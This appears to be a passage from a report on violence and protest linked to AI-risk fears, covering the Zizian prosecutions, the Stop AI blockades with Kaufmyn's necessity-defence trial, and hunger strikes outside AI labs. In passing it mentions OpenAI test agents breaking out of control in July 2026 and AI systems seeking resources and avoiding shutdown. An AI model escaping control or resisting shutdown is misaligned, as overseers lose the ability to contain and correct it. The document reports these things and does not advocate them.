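In February 2025 a Maryland landowner came across strangers dressed in black who were living in box trucks near his house. He called the police, who arrested LaSota, Zajko and Blank. There have been no further deaths linked to the group since then.

The usual count of six deaths therefore combines four people whom members allegedly murdered with two members, Borhanian and Bauckholt, who were shot by others. A man who said he was defending himself shot Borhanian, and a federal agent shot Bauckholt. In a letter from jail quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zajko wrote that "my friends and I aren't a murder cult and haven't murdered 6 people", but prosecutors do not allege that the group murdered all six.

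### Where the prosecutions stand

WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven people were in jail awaiting trial early in 2026. No case over the killings is known to have gone to a jury since. All seven are presumed innocent.

| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind in 2022; murder of Borhanian | Joint trial due to start in January 2027, after delays over a defendant's fitness to stand trial |
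| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind in 2025 | Awaiting trial in early 2026; could face the death penalty |
| Teresa Youngblut | Federal charges of murdering Maland and assaulting two other agents | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty; pretrial hearing in September 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; gun charges in Vermont; gun and drug charges in Maryland | Charged with the murders in June 2026; denies them |
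| Ziz LaSota | Federal charge of having guns while a fugitive; state charges in Maryland and Pennsylvania | Pleaded not guilty to the federal charge; will represent herself; faces no charge over any killing |
| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Faces no charge over any killing |

Prosecutors took three and a half years to bring the Pennsylvania case. VTDigger (2026) reported that Tanner Rouse, the district attorney, admitted "we don't have a smoking gun" and described many small pieces of evidence. Rouse says he is certain that Zajko was in the house and arranged the deaths, but he is not certain that she fired the shots, and he does not know who helped her. Law & Crime reports an allegation that she later drew up a list of mistakes made in the killings. Before she was charged, Zajko suggested in a court filing that her father might have killed her mother and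 then himself. A Maryland trooper had written that Blank was under investigation for the same deaths, but Blank's lawyer says he should not be kept in jail merely because of who he was arrested with.

The two sides disagree about how the Vermont shooting began. *'Substantial concerns'* (Keays, 2026) describes a July filing by Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, who argues that the agents used a false pretext for the stop. The agents had watched the pair for days after a hotel worker reported their tactical clothing. They later said they stopped the car over immigration concerns, but according to Barth they had already checked Bauckholt's visa and found it valid. He says the agents decided to remove the two by force more than half an hour into the stop, and that the shooting started only after that decision.

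Barth also asked the court to make prosecutors preserve the phones of every officer involved. Prosecutors called the request "impractical, invasive, and unsupported by law" (VTDigger, 2026). *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that the dispute led to a hearing on September 28, the first in the case for more than a year. Even if Barth is right about the stop, that alone would not make it lawful to shoot an agent. But it would make it less likely that the shooting was planned, because the agents chose the time and place.

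LaSota's case has also moved slowly. In March 2026 her lawyer said that she could not follow the proceedings, and a judge ordered an evaluation of her competency. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself on the federal gun charge. American courts allow this only for defendants they consider competent, so she has presumably been found competent, at least in the federal case.

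### Veganism, threats and the quarrel with MIRI

LaSota and her friends held many unusual beliefs, including that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. Only a few of these beliefs could plausibly be relevant to a motive for violence.

The Zizians are radical vegans who regard eating meat as a grave crime because they believe animals matter as much as people. To someone who believes this, neighbours, relatives and officials take part in an atrocity every day. That could weaken a person's sense of obligation to ordinary people and their laws, but the belief cannot explain a killing by itself, since many vegans think something similar and hurt nobody.

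Their approach to threats came from decision theory, the study of how to make choices. In 2010 Yudkowsky proposed "timeless decision theory", under which you should choose as if you were setting the output of your whole decision process, including in the mind of anyone who predicts you. If a blackmailer demands $10 and threatens to do $100 of damage, paying is cheaper once the threat has arrived. But a blackmailer who can foresee that you never pay has no reason to threaten you, so being someone who always refuses may cost less over a lifetime.

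The argument works only if the other side can predict what you will do and cares about the prediction. With these figures, someone who always pays loses $10 to every potential blackmailer, while someone who always refuses loses $100 to each one who goes ahead anyway, so refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one in ten go ahead.

LaSota's circle took the theory to demand absolute resistance to blackmail and to much else that they considered wrong, apparently including ordinary social norms. Applying this to the law is a disastrous mistake, because courts and police are set up to carry on when people defy them, so nearly all of their "threats" go ahead. Refusing to give in also doesn't require attacking anyone. A person with such a rule could see a landlord's lawsuit or a roadside stop as extortion. The pattern of the cases fits that reading, but it is a guess about motive, and the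 known charges do not depend on it.

The group's hostility to MIRI and CFAR was partly moral and partly personal. They thought MIRI wanted an AI that would be friendly to humans but do nothing to help animals. They also thought the rationalist leaders had betrayed their own principles. Yudkowsky's fiction popularised "heroic responsibility", the idea that you remain responsible for how things turn out even if you hand the problem to someone in authority. LaSota's followers took this idea very seriously and believed mainstream rationalists did not.

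### Is this AI risk extremism?

News reports have often described the Zizians in passing as opponents of AI. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025), for example, calls them an "anti-AI group". WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) more accurately describes the group as focused on veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence.

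The Zizians had ties to the rationalist and AI safety communities. LaSota came to the Bay Area to join a community that was trying to save the world, largely from AI, and she once wrote that transgender women were uniquely suited to AI safety research. Bauckholt became interested in rationalism after a CFAR event in 2019. After his arrest, Snyder dictated a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, saying he had once been a follower. The group also took its vocabulary and its sense that everything was at stake from these communities. Its members were preoccupied with "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Because they were already committed to resisting every threat, the thought experiment led them to see AI as a blackmailer.

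None of the dead worked on AI. They were a landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania, a border agent and two of the group's own members. The alleged motive for killing Lind in 2025 was to silence a witness, and the 2022 attack on him followed a rent dispute. Rouse said it was difficult to say what had led to the Zajkos' deaths, but the family was estranged. In the Vermont case, the prosecution and the defence both say the shooting followed a stop by federal agents. Nobody in the group is accused of attacking an AI company, a researcher or a data centre. The nearest they came to an AI target was the 2019 protest, where their grievances were about discrimination, money and animals as well as AI.

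"Anti-AI" also misdescribes what the Zizians wanted. They called themselves vegan anarchotranshumanists, and transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits. They objected to MIRI's work because they thought its AI would have the wrong values. They wanted a friendly AI to care about animals too, which is different from wanting AI banned, and they made no known demand for a pause or a treaty.

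Fear of an AI apocalypse may have contributed to the violence at an earlier stage. Without it these people might never have met, and a person who believes that the future of all life depends on a few clear-sighted friends may find it easier to justify protecting them by any means. This explanation is plausible but very hard to test, since thousands of people read the same essays, attended the same workshops and never hurt anyone. The Zizians also shared poverty, hostility to the police, estrangement from their families and loyalty to friends in jail, which could explain more of the violence.

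Violent extremism means supporting or using violence to advance an ideology. Nothing prosecutors have alleged so far suggests that the killings were meant to advance a cause connected with AI, so I would not count them as AI risk extremism. They still belong in its history because they show what can happen at the edges of a community that tells talented young people the world may be about to end. The later claim that the 2026 attack on Altman's home was the first violence in the name of AI safety depends on excluding these killings, and evidence at the trials could change that classification.

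### Exclusions, warnings and self-criticism

Well before anyone died, Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. In a long warning published after the 2019 protest, an anonymous rationalist coined the name "Zizians", called the group a cult, and blamed a member's suicide in 2018 on a form of sleep deprivation that the group practised. LaSota replied that the member had not done it correctly.

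In February 2023, after the attack on Lind and the deaths in Pennsylvania, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan posted another warning on LessWrong, titled "A community alert about Ziz". Some rationalists had therefore noticed the danger before it reached the newspapers in 2025.

The warnings did not stop the recruiting. Bauckholt reportedly cut off her friends in autumn 2023 and Youngblut hers in May 2024, both after Filan's post. Exclusion protected CFAR's events but did little for people who had already left or who trusted LaSota more than her critics. It may have confirmed what she told them about the institutions, although I know of no good evidence either way. A CFAR employee later said that LaSota had sought out smart transgender women who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated", and a notice on a web forum is least likely to help people in that position.

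Once the killings became national news, prominent rationalists distanced themselves from the group. Yudkowsky refused to read Snyder's statement, saying that "audience should not be a reward for crime". Salamon compared the group's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. Some rationalists also asked why their community kept producing groups like this one. In a 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan argued that the movement's promises were partly to blame. Its founding texts suggest that a reader can learn to think far better than other people and then help save humanity. This appeals to people who badly want someone to show them how, and some of them find a small group that claims to know.

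Brennan was especially wary of groups whose members live and work together, spend long hours analysing each other's minds and lose touch with everyone else. Members of such a group have nobody left to tell them that a conclusion is mad. People can guard against this by keeping friends and a job outside the group, and by not having the same people as housemates, employers and confidants. These precautions are sensible whatever one thinks about AI, and taking them doesn't require downplaying the danger.

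## Blockades of AI company offices and the first trial

Stop AI's members blocked OpenAI's premises in San Francisco at least four times between September 2024 and February 2025. They broke the law openly, in front of reporters, and wanted to explain their reasons to a jury. A jury first heard a case in June 2026, and the only defendant was Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old retired teacher.

### Four blockades at OpenAI

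Stop AI listed the first three blockades in an invitation to a trial it expected in January 2025. Activists blocked the road in front of OpenAI on September 12, 2024, and the entrance to another OpenAI building on September 24 and October 21. The defendants were the group's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter. They already planned to plead necessity, arguing that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. They expected the trial to be postponed, and it was. They went back to OpenAI while the charges were still pending.

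On February 22, 2025, Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front doors at OpenAI's headquarters. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would try to stop the company from building AGI, and invited others to join "this act of civil disobedience". Several people, including Kaufmyn, sat down in front of the doors. The offices were closed that Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, so the chain can't have kept many people from working.

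OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years and had protested for decades, including against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America. She said that presentations about AI had convinced her that every human life was at stake, and sooner than most people would think. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do", she told reporters before a court hearing in November 2025, and asked them what they would do.

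### What Stop AI owes to Gene Sharp

These tactics have a long history. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp catalogued 198 nonviolent methods, which he grouped into protest and persuasion (marches, vigils), noncooperation (strikes, boycotts) and intervention (including sit-ins, obstruction and hunger strikes). Sharp also listed "seeking imprisonment" and the "reverse trial", in which defendants use the courtroom to accuse the people who put them on trial. Stop AI's members have tried nearly all of these methods of intervention.

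The debt may be mostly indirect, since Kaufmyn and Reichstadter came from older movements that had used the same methods for decades. In a video from his 2022 bridge protest, which UnHerd quotes, Reichstadter said "Civil resistance works" and urged viewers to learn about it. His phrase is almost the title of *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2011 study by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who built on Sharp's ideas.

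Sharp's theory fits Stop AI less well than his list does. He argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of officials, soldiers, workers and ordinary subjects, and lose power when those people stop cooperating. OpenAI similarly depends on its engineers, investors, customers and chip suppliers. A few outsiders blocking the door aren't withholding anything the company needs. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI have far more of this power, though so far they have used it only to sign the statement. A blockade can at best persuade people like them to do more.

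### The subpoena on stage

In November 2025, a member of the activists' defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena, an order to testify at the trial, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Reichstadter said that Altman would have to answer for "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". The incident made national news. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) listed it among the group's direct actions, although serving a subpoena is legal.

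Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw it out. On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. She also issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had just broken with the group and did not appear. The trial was due to start on December 5, but the court postponed it again. The day before, police had arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly violating an order to stay away, and the county jail held him without bond.

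A judge quashed the subpoena that December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it and thought it would be "more than appropriate" for Altman to testify if the court let her plead necessity.

Sam Altman's testimony would probably have added little. Kaufmyn liked to cite his remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us", and he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but both could be quoted without calling him as a witness. He might have helped show that her fear was reasonable, though he could hardly have shown that chaining OpenAI's doors would make anyone safer.

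### The necessity defence, element by element

The necessity defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm when no lawful alternative existed. The textbook case is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California the defendant has to prove it, and the state's standard jury instructions require her to show that it is more likely than not that:

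- she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
- she believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm, and a reasonable person would have believed it too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Kaufmyn easily meets the last condition, since she did not build the technology, and nobody seems to doubt that her belief was sincere. The other conditions are much harder for her to meet.

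**Imminence.** Kaufmyn said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. That is very soon, but nothing was about to happen at OpenAI that Saturday. Reichstadter made a better argument by comparing humanity to people being pushed towards a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". On this view, the danger is imminent if the last chance to prevent the harm is near, even if the harm itself is years away. This is sound reasoning about danger but a poor legal rule, because every day would count as an emergency as long as nobody knows where the edge is.

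The jury would also have had to find her timescale reasonable. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, which Stop AI's members often cite, covers three decades. The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026, after her trial, cannot support her defense, which depends on what she could reasonably believe in February 2025.

The police offered Kaufmyn a lawful alternative on the spot when they pointed to the pavement. She could fairly answer that standing there would not have stopped OpenAI, but she could also have lobbied, sued or campaigned, as PauseAI was doing. Activists reply that such methods had failed, and the companies did ignore the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but failing to persuade people does not mean there was no lawful way to try. Kaufmyn weakened her own case after the verdict when she explained that Stop AI was turning its attention to city legislators because "they're the ones that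 need to stop those companies".

The causal link is the weakest part of the case. The police soon cut the chain, the building was closed anyway, and OpenAI's competitors were unaffected. Stop AI was counting on publicity. Reichstadter said that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", and attention might conceivably lead to a treaty that prevents a catastrophe, but only if a great many voters, legislators and foreign governments each decided to act.

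American courts have usually rejected the necessity defense for such indirect protests. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that necessity never excuses "indirect" civil disobedience, where people break one law to protest against something else. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, but its reasoning closely fits Kaufmyn's case because she was not protesting against trespass law.

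**Proportion.** Chaining a door does trivial harm compared with the death of everyone on Earth. If one blockade lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion (an invented number), it would save eight lives on average, given a world population of about eight billion. But the same reasoning would excuse much worse crimes, so long as they saved slightly more lives on average than they took. Proportion therefore rules out almost nothing when the feared harm is extinction. Courts then have to rely on the tests of imminence, lawful alternatives and causation to keep the defence from excusing a firebombing, which is a good reason to apply those tests strictly.

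### A pipeline valve and four chickens

Before jurors can consider the defence, the judge decides whether the defendant has some evidence for every element. If not, the judge can exclude the defence and most of the evidence for it.

This happened to Ken Ward, a climate activist who closed the emergency valve on an oil sands pipeline in Washington State in October 2016. His causal link was stronger than Kaufmyn's because he did briefly stop the oil, but the judge barred him from arguing necessity, so he could not call climate experts and had only his own testimony. The first jury could not agree on a verdict. The second convicted him of burglary but deadlocked on sabotage, according to Common Dreams' *Sentence for "Valve-Turner" Climate Activist Ken Ward*, a press release from his supporters. The judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody and 30 days of community service.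 According to the release, jurors told Ward's side that they had convicted him reluctantly.

In 2019 a state appeals court reversed the conviction. It held that Ward had enough evidence of necessity to put before a jury, including evidence that years of lawful campaigning had achieved little, and that the judge had violated his constitutional right to present a defence. The precedent helps activists, but it has limits. Washington's test, unlike the California test in Kaufmyn's case, does not list imminence as a separate element. And in 2021 Washington's supreme court ruled against George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked coal and oil trains in Spokane, finding that he had reasonable legal alternatives.

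The link between action and result is even more direct for animal rescuers in California, because taking a chicken out of a slaughterhouse saves that chicken. In June 2023, Zoe Rosenberg and others from the group Direct Action Everywhere took four birds from a poultry plant in Petaluma. She called it a rescue, but prosecutors disputed the facts behind that claim, according to the Sonoma County District Attorney's *Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days Jail After Jury Trial Conviction* (2025). The defence had no veterinary evidence and photographs of only two of the birds, none showing the injuries Rosenberg had described. The group had also advertised an unspecified action for that date months in advance, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

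The jury convicted Rosenberg of felony conspiracy and three misdemeanours. The judge sentenced her to 90 days in jail, 60 of which she could serve in alternatives such as home confinement. But activists sometimes win such cases. In March 2023 a jury in Merced County acquitted two people who had taken two chickens from a slaughterhouse truck.

Kaufmyn had to rely on a forecast about systems that did not yet exist and on the judgement of experts who disagree with one another, whereas an animal rescuer can at least show the jury a particular bird and describe its condition.

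### Did Kaufmyn's jury consider necessity?

Stop AI had promised that the trial would be the first time in history that ordinary jurors were asked about the threat of extinction from AI. But only about 20 supporters, most of them wearing red, gathered on the steps of City Hall on the morning of June 1, 2026, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told the supporters that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Goldman reported that the attack on Altman's home seven weeks earlier had brought new scrutiny of Stop AI's blockades, although the group condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member.

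Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity before Judge Michael Begert. It is uncertain whether Begert let the jury consider this defence, but some evidence suggests he did. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence, and Ward could not call a witness like that because his judge had excluded necessity. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, also says the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which implies that they weighed the question.

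Neither sign is conclusive. A judge can admit an expert's evidence for another purpose, such as showing what the defendant intended, or can hear all the evidence and decline to instruct the jury on necessity. Kaufmyn had expected the trial to take about ten days if the judge allowed the defence and less if he did not. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on June 9, the seventh working day, without mentioning necessity. The jurors probably heard a lot about the danger of AI, but the judge may never have told them they could acquit her because of it.

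Even if he did tell them, their verdict would not show that they thought AI was safe. A juror could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted Kaufmyn because she could have moved to the pavement.

### The verdict and seven days in jail

The jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. The prosecutor's announcement describes the last offence as refusing to disperse "at a riot". But the section of California's penal code that covers this offence also applies to unlawful assemblies, and nobody has described the sit-in as a riot.

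On June 22, Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She had to serve only seven because each day in jail counted as two, Mishaan explained in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said the judge had dismissed the business interference count "because of first amendment issues". If so, only three of the four convictions stand, although press reports in August still mentioned the dismissed charge.

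Kaufmyn said the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans", given Russell's testimony. She began her sentence on August 14, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). She seems to be the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. IBTimes UK and several other outlets believed she was the first to be jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in jail awaiting trial.

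She gave a telephone interview from jail, which Democracy Now! broadcast in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She warned that AI might kill everyone, but she also blamed it for mass surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and killings in Gaza. Listing these harms may win over people who find extinction far-fetched, but it would make a weaker case for necessity than extinction alone, because many of them were already under way in many places and chaining one door could not have prevented them.

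Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". The concern has some basis, because a chained door can trap people in a fire. But her office's account mentions no one who was hurt or trapped, and the four counts, which all concern trespass, obstruction or unlawful assembly, do not require proof that anyone was in danger.

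Kaufmyn's supporters called her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". Khan (2026) reports this in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* and condemns her imprisonment on behalf of the Human Rights Research Center, arguing that the authorities should not punish peaceful protesters disproportionately. The comparison is inexact because Parks refused to obey the segregation rule she thought unjust, while Kaufmyn broke ordinary laws to draw attention to a different issue.

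The punishment was not especially harsh either. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. She had said beforehand that she was "willing to accept the consequences", and that willingness is part of what distinguishes civil disobedience from ordinary lawbreaking.

### From OpenAI's lobbyists to Anthropic's stock market debut

Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, students occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office. The occupation ended after two hours, when police removed 13 of them, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. Khan reports that more than 30 people took part and that police arrested the 13 for unlawful entry. The students were protesting about jobs, water use and the political influence of technology companies, so by then the tactic had spread to people whose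 main worry was not extinction.

Protesters blockaded Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day its shares began trading on Wall Street. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, describes them as AI researchers and community members. Police arrested some of them, but it is unclear whether prosecutors have charged anyone.

This was a much better day for publicity than a Saturday when the offices were closed. The blockade could not have stopped the share sale, which did not depend on anyone entering the building. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay eleven days later, but there is no sign that the blockade influenced him.

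Anyone who faces charges could offer a jury better evidence of danger than Kaufmyn had, including the July break-out and Amodei's essays. But they would find it harder to argue that they had no lawful alternative, because by November 2026 company executives, their employees and state legislators were openly asking for limits.

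## Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Blockades put pressure on a company by obstructing it, whereas a hunger striker can protest outside the same office without obstructing anyone and physically harms only himself. Guido Reichstadter turned to hunger striking in September 2025, while he still faced charges over the OpenAI blockades. Two men in London began their own hunger strikes within a week, and another man began one outside Anthropic in November 2026. By early December 2026, no company had met any of their demands.

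### Three fasts in September 2025

Reichstadter, then 45, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on September 1. According to UnHerd, he had left Stop AI in August after internal disputes, so he was acting on his own. In April 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. This time he took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories.

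On the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and he planned to continue the strike until he got one. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists his three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gives him the right to risk other people's lives.

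Anthropic did not respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. UnHerd does not report why. In his closing statement, he denounced a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race".

Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, sat down outside Google DeepMind's London offices on September 5. His statement, reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), said he was there to support Reichstadter, but he asked for much less. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025) reports that Trazzi had looked for a request that would make the world better and that Hassabis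 might agree to within a couple of weeks. Trazzi complained that many people had misread it as a demand to stop at once. DeepMind could have made the promise and kept developing its models, because its rivals had not stopped.

Denys Sheremet joined him on the third day and made the same request. Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI in Amsterdam after deciding that the main problem was companies racing to build human-level systems, rather than a technical one. He pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and thought someone who says such things should act accordingly.

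Trazzi fainted, and on September 11 he ended his fast on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet continued alone. He had said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, and he finished before Reichstadter, probably because he had reached the limit he had set. Trazzi said a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter, but DeepMind did not respond publicly.

Four months later Hassabis came close to giving one. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so", he replied, according to Robert Wright's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Nothing ties his answer to the strike, and he said he had long hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI drew near. He also said only that he would probably advocate a pause, and did not commit his company to one. Still, Trazzi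 seems to have judged fairly well how far Hassabis might be willing to go.

### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

On November 23, 2026, four days after protesters blockaded Anthropic's headquarters, Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a fast outside the same building. He wanted the company to "stop doing RSI". As Davis (2026) notes in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, Anthropic had disclosed that month that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against RSI. Callender published eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) sets them out:

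1. Anthropic puts a warning on every one of its products, headed "AI might kill everyone".
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI in the United States.
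5. Callender decides that he could spend his time better on something else, such as improving human cognition.
6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits he has set for himself.

The last four are reasons to go home, not demands. Of the other four, Anthropic could meet only the first two alone, and the second would have meant giving up its business days after its shares began trading. In practice, he was asking Anthropic for a warning label. The label would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being shut down, how long researchers have discussed extinction, and what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Anthropic had already warned investors in its share prospectus that AI could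 end humanity, and Callender wanted it to warn its customers too. The label would cost little to print, but few companies would volunteer to add one while their competitors did not. He intended to take the same demand to OpenAI next, and he asked Californians to phone the governor's office and press for a special legislative session on RSI.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several others sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Callender thought he could last 40 days or more, which he said would be "bad press for Anthropic". (That headline ran on November 27, the fifth day counting from November 23.) In the latest report, on December 2, Pho found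 him still there on his tenth day.

Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on November 30, the eighth day of the fast, but no evidence links the two. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had recently decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, and so moved the start from November to January. He says no incident prompted the decision. Because training had been due to start in November, Anthropic may well have decided on the delay before Callender stopped eating. A six-week delay meets none of his conditions, and he was still fasting two days after the announcement.

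### How a hunger strike exerts pressure

A hunger strike can influence people by demonstrating the striker's sincerity through hardship or by putting moral pressure on a target, and each works only under certain conditions.

Anyone can say that AI will kill everyone, and a cynic may suspect that people who say so want attention or funding. A hunger strike is stronger evidence of sincerity, because going without food for weeks is a lot to endure for a belief you don't hold. Suppose, for illustration, that an onlooker thinks an activist is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, and that sincere activists are ten times as likely as pretenders to go on hunger strike. When the activist stops eating, the onlooker should raise the probability that he is sincere from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

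Showing that an activist is sincere hardly affects the probability that he is right, since sincere people are wrong about all sorts of things. How well a hunger strike signals sincerity also depends on the audience. People have to hear about the fast, have doubted the striker's sincerity beforehand, and not attribute his behaviour to mental illness. The signal works best on someone who thinks nobody really believes in the danger, on the grounds that anyone who did would be doing something drastic about it. It does little to persuade someone who wants to know why a computer program would kill anyone.

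A hunger strike exerts moral pressure by making its target responsible for ending the striker's suffering. For this to work, the target must be able to grant the demand, and doing so must be less burdensome than the shame of refusing. People whose opinion the target cares about must blame the target rather than the striker. The target must also believe that the striker will hold out.

Prisoners are better placed than most hunger strikers to win concessions, because the state controls their lives and is responsible for their health. In 1981 ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death over demands that included the right to wear their own clothes. The British government refused to give in during the strike, but let prisoners wear their own clothes within days of its end. Anthropic had no such duty to Reichstadter, who was free to go home and eat at any time, and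 he was asking it to abandon its main activity.

A striker who is free can still have a large effect if a movement is ready to rally round him. Associated Press' *Indian activist Wangchuk ends 26-day hunger strike* (2026) describes how Sonam Wangchuk's fast that July helped to galvanise one of India's largest protests in recent years. Wangchuk was already prominent, police had forcibly moved him to a hospital, and the protesters had an easily understood demand, that the education minister resign. But the minister was still in office when Wangchuk ended his fast. Two other men joined Reichstadter, who fasted four days longer than Wangchuk.

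### The argument on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum

Most people who debated the 2025 strikes on these two forums shared at least some of the strikers' fears. Defenders liked Reichstadter's appeal to treat the emergency as real. One LessWrong commenter thought it reasonable to try to make extinction risk an idea the public takes seriously, and suggested that a drastic tactic might achieve the most while very few people were using it.

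The choice of Anthropic needed more defending because many on the forums considered it the most careful of the leading companies. Trazzi, writing shortly before he began his own fast, agreed that it was more safety-conscious than its rivals but saw this as an advantage. He argued that many of its employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments inside the company. Amodei had often warned about AI and would look inconsistent if he had the striker removed, whereas OpenAI, after Stop AI's blockades, would probably have removed him sooner. Reichstadter had a similar hope. On a video call with Sheremet, he retold the story of Abraham, who bargained with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people lived there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic".

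A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the strike had no chance of forcing Anthropic to act and that Anthropic was not even the most famous company involved. The critic argued that the news would reach only people who already agreed, and that attention from that circle might tempt others to copy the strike. The critic thought the strike looked more like self-harm than protest and reported the post to the moderators.

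Someone who had spoken to Trazzi before he started argued on LessWrong that a company can wait out a striker who is not willing to die and should still ignore one who is. If the striker dies, the movement loses a person who could have done more by staying alive. A company that gave in would also encourage more strikes. This argument is convincing against fasting as a threat, but much weaker against fasting as publicity. Sheremet had announced that he would leave within three weeks, so he was clearly not threatening to starve to death.

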